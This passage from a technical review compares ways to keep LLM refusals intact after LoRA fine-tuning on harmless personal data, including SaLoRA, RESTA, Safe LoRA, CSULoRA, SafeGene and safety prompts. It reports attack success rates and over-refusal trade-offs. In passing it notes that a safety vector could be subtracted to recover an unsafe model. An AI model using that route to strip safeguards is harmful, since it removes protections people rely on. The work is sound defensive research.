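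Results were more modest in a comparison on other requests. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, trained Qwen2.5 models on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, and averaged the attack success rate over two sets of harmful requests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 35.4% before training, 47.5% after ordinary training and 36.8% with SaLoRA. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43.4%, 54.8% and 46.4%. (The 46.4% is the mean of the four published task results. The paper prints an average of 41.2%, which doesn't match them.) SaLoRA thus prevented most of the increase in both models.

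SaLoRA requires little enough extra computation for home use. Preparing it for the Alpaca run took about seven minutes on one data-center graphics card, compared with three hours of training. The adapter file is twice the usual size because it also stores the starting values. $U$ depends only on the original model and public prompts, so the developers of a tool like Panza could compute it once and give it to every user.

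SaLoRA's effect on style is uncertain. Llama-2-7B scored slightly higher on commonsense questions with SaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA, but those questions don't test whether the model can imitate a writer's voice. The protected directions come from the model's whole output on refusals, which includes its polite, formal manner as well as its judgment that a request is harmful. An adapter that can't change those directions might have more trouble learning a blunt style, such as writing two short sentences and signing them "David".

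*RefusalGuard* also protects selected directions, but it uses small learned edits to the model's internal states instead of a LoRA adapter. It finds directions linked to refusing and adds a training penalty for edits along them. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on harmless medical questions, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 4% with *RefusalGuard*, compared with 35% with ordinary LoRA, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5%, compared with 79.2%. The benefit may be smaller where ordinary training does less damage to refusals, as it did for Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The main *RefusalGuard* experiments also trained on ten harmful examples, which are unlike the data in a typical inbox.

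SaRFT and the five-token objective of Qi, Panda and colleagues instead keep the model's predictions close to the original model's. The five-token objective could work poorly for email because its penalty would make it harder for the adapter to learn greetings, which are among the most personal parts of a message.

### Repairs to a finished adapter

Some remedies work on the trained weights, so they don't need access to the user's messages. They can be used on an adapter that already exists, and by a company that hosts adapters but shouldn't read its customers' messages.

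RESTA adds back what fine-tuning may have taken away. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat by training it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives a "safety vector", which they add to the fine-tuned model:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\left(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

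They set $\gamma$, the strength of the correction, to 0.5. In the version that worked best for adapters, they also zeroed a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes before the correction and scaled up the rest to compensate.

The tests used adapters trained on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, program code, and school mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1%, compared with about 1.5% for the original model. On a fourth set, written for the study, it lowered the share from 33.6% to 12.2%, compared with 2.2% for the original model. This set should have been the easiest, since the 100 questions used to make the unsafe copy came from it.

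People who write in other languages would get less protection. When Bhardwaj and colleagues translated their questions into Vietnamese, adapters trained on Chinese or English instructions gave unsafe answers to 53.6% of them. RESTA cut this to 27.4%, still above the original model's 10.2%.

How much RESTA harms the user's task depends on the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues found drops of about a point or less on most of their tasks, which were largely multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on a test of whether models follow precise instructions about how to write an answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.6% before training, 83.0% after it and 66.5% after RESTA, so the repair removed more than the training had added. The training data included harmful examples, which may have affected the result. Still,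 writing an email in someone's style is more like following precise writing instructions than answering multiple-choice questions.

A developer could compute the safety vector once and distribute it to everyone, but anyone who has the vector can subtract it from the original model to recover the unsafe copy.

Safe LoRA, a 2024 method by Hsu and colleagues, needs no unsafe copy. It compares the aligned model with its base version, layer by layer:

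$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

It treats the main directions of $V$ as the ones that matter for safety, and in selected layers it discards the part of the adapter's update that lies outside them. Li and colleagues found that this lowered Llama-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers after Alpaca training from 31.7% to 14.5%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the method recovered over half of the loss in the larger Qwen model but less than a quarter in the smaller one. Results depend on the threshold used to select layers, and a home user would have no easy way to choose it.

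CSULoRA shrinks the suspect parts of the update instead of discarding them. It finds the main directions of $V$ on both the input side and the output side of a layer, then splits the update into four blocks, according to whether each side lies inside or outside those directions. The block that is inside on both sides stays as it is. Each other block $b$ keeps a fraction

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

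where $E$ is the sum of a block's squared entries and $E_{\text{in}}$ belongs to the block that stays. Suppose that block holds 10% of the total, the two mixed blocks hold 20% each, and the block outside on both sides holds 50%. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 15%, so CSULoRA multiplies the mixed blocks by 0.43 and the outside block by 0.23. Finally it compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank. The calculation needs no training, no safety examples and none of the user's messages.

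The published results for CSULoRA come only from training that included harmful data. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones because they found that harmless data alone weakened refusals inconsistently. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, measured by searching responses for refusal phrases, and the score for following precise instructions.

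| | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks | Llama-3.2-3B: instructions | Gemma-3-4B: attacks | Gemma-3-4B: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA did best on safety in both models, although in Llama it lost about 40% of the gain from training. SaLoRA did poorly, but this doesn't contradict its results on Alpaca, because this version used only 64 safety examples and was trained on data that directly taught harmful answers.

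In theory, CSULoRA and Safe LoRA may not work as well on personal data. Suppose fine-tuning undid a tenth of the alignment training, making the update $-0.1V$. This update lies along the main directions of $V$ but has the opposite sign, so both methods would treat it as safe and keep nearly all of it. Bach and colleagues found that some harmless training does move an aligned model's predictions back towards those of its base version. $V$ also covers everything else the developers taught the model after the first stage, including how to follow instructions and sound like an assistant. The methods may therefore shrink what is new in a person's style while leaving some of the damage in place. A test on a few email adapters would show whether this happens in practice.

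Both methods also need the base version of the model, which developers don't always release. If it is available, the user has to download it once, and that download may be several times larger than all the other data in the process.

### A reusable safety adapter

A person who retrains every month would have to repeat most repairs each time. SafeGene is meant for this situation. It starts with an aligned model and a slightly damaged copy, then trains an adapter that makes the copy answer harmful requests as the aligned model does, without disturbing its answers to ordinary ones. It keeps this safety adapter only in the layers that react more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. A user then loads the safety adapter alongside a personal adapter and tunes one number per layer to set how strongly the safety adapter acts there.

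Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models, each fine-tuned on 9,000 examples from four harmless tasks. The average attack success rate was 32.2% before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% with SafeGene. Average accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. The reduction in attack success ranged from 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points for the smaller Qwen2.5 model.

The starting rate of 32.2% is suspiciously high for aligned models and probably reflects a strict judge. A second judge counted 56 successful attacks in 2,400 tests of the original Qwen2.5-7B, 80 after fine-tuning and 11 with SafeGene. By that count, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by only one percentage point, which left little damage to repair.

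For personal use, the tuning step may not be worth doing. It needs safety examples that suit the user's task, and skipping it by leaving every number at 1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Without that step, a user could download the safety adapter once and load it with each new personal adapter. However, Wang and colleagues tested the safety adapter on separately trained models, not on one model through successive rounds of retraining. All four tasks also had short, fixed answers, so the results don't show whether using two adapters together would make a person's style less distinct.

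### The format of the prompt

The easiest remedy changes only the prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on school mathematics using several prompt formats, then tested each version with every format. The formats included the plain chat format, one that added the standard Alpaca wording, and one that added Meta's safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful but safe. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4.

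| Format in training | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain chat | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In every column, the rate is highest when the model was trained and tested with the same format. Surprisingly, the safety prompt gave little protection to a model trained with it throughout. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend training without a safety prompt and adding one only when the model is used.

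The researchers say they don't understand well why this works. Gradient overlap between similar inputs offers a partial explanation. Also, training a model on thousands of mathematics answers that follow a safety prompt doesn't teach it to connect the prompt with refusing.

The remedy also worked on other data and on another model. After Llama-2 was trained on general instructions from OpenOrca, switching from the plain format to the safety prompt lowered the attack success rate from 36.3% to 2.5% without reducing accuracy on science questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on mathematics, the switch lowered the rate from 22.8% to 4.5%. On the harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, the safety prompt lowered the rate from 22% to 5%, a better result than adding 2,483 refusals to the training data.

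Changing the prompt format after training can also weaken what the model learned. Training with the plain format raised mathematics accuracy from 20.3% to 33.4%. Adding the safety prompt at use reduced it to 30.0%, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. A model trained with Alpaca's wording fell from 33.1% to 21.8% when tested with the safety prompt instead. A personal adapter could lose its user's voice in the same way if the new prompt differed too much from those used in training.

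Panza uses the same standing instruction in training and at use, which is riskier according to these results. Its users could keep that instruction for style and add a safety prompt only when they write with the finished assistant. When Lyu and colleagues placed reminders both before and after the request, the attack success rate fell to 0.2% and the model kept most of its gain in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that such a reminder lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 9.4% after Alpaca training, and from 4.4% to 2.9% when they combined it with SaLoRA.

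### Over-refusal

The main experiments in these studies measured answers to harmful requests and performance on the training task, so they do not show whether a repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues say this should be checked before anyone relies on SafeGene. Such refusals are a real possibility, because SafeGene and CSULoRA pushed some attack success rates below those of the original models, and SaLoRA did the same for Mistral. Those models may have become better at recognizing harm or more inclined to refuse anything suspicious.

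The balance between preventing harmful answers and avoiding needless refusals matters more for a personal assistant than for a public one. Suppose a user sends 1,000 ordinary requests for every harmful one. A remedy that cuts the share of harmful requests the model answers from 30% to 5% prevents one harmful answer in about 4,000 requests. If it also makes the model refuse an extra 1% of ordinary requests, the user gets about 40 needless refusals over those 4,000 requests. One harmful answer can do far more damage than 40 refusals, so the remedy may still be worthwhile. But the user notices the refusals and may remove the protection because of them.

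Personal writing also contains many things that could trigger a false refusal, such as a joke about murdering a colleague for taking the last biscuit. A remedy that works perfectly on school mathematics might therefore still fail on personal writing.

### Choosing a remedy for personal use

The percentages in this table all come from training on harmless data, but the models, requests and judges differ. They show whether each remedy helped, but not which one helped most.

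| Remedy | What it needs | Result on harmless data | Work at each retraining | Main risk to personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | A few hundred refusals | 31.8% to about 20% | Longer training | Over-refusal |
| SaLoRA | About 300 harmful prompts with safe replies | 31.7% to 4.4% | Minutes of preparation | May block part of the user's style |
| RESTA | An unsafe copy of the model | 18.6% to 5.1% | One addition | Large loss in a test of precise writing |
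| Safe LoRA | The base version | 31.7% to 14.5% | One projection | Depends on a threshold |
| CSULoRA | The base version | Not tested | One calculation | May shrink what is new in the user's style |
| SafeGene | A ready-made safety adapter | 39.9% to 28.4% | Little or none | Over-refusal |
| Safety prompt at use | Nothing | 11.0% to 1.1% | None | May weaken what the adapter learned |

For someone training at home, the safety prompt is the best first step. It is free, works on an existing adapter, and is easy to remove if it spoils the style. Refusal examples in the adapter's own format make sense to add at the next retraining. SaLoRA has better evidence than the other methods that change the weights, but most users would need their training software to include it. RESTA, Safe LoRA and CSULoRA make more sense for a company that has to repair many finished adapters, if it first checks them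 on harmless data and measures the effect on style.

Because an adapter is separate from the model, a simpler safeguard is also possible, though these studies don't test it. The software could send each request to the original model first, with the adapter switched off, and load the adapter only if the original model starts to answer. Refusals usually show in the first few words, so the check would add little delay, and retraining the adapter could never weaken it. The check would keep the original model's false refusals as well as its correct ones. It also wouldn't stop the adapter from mentioning someone's operation in reply to an innocent question, because the original model wouldn't refuse the question.
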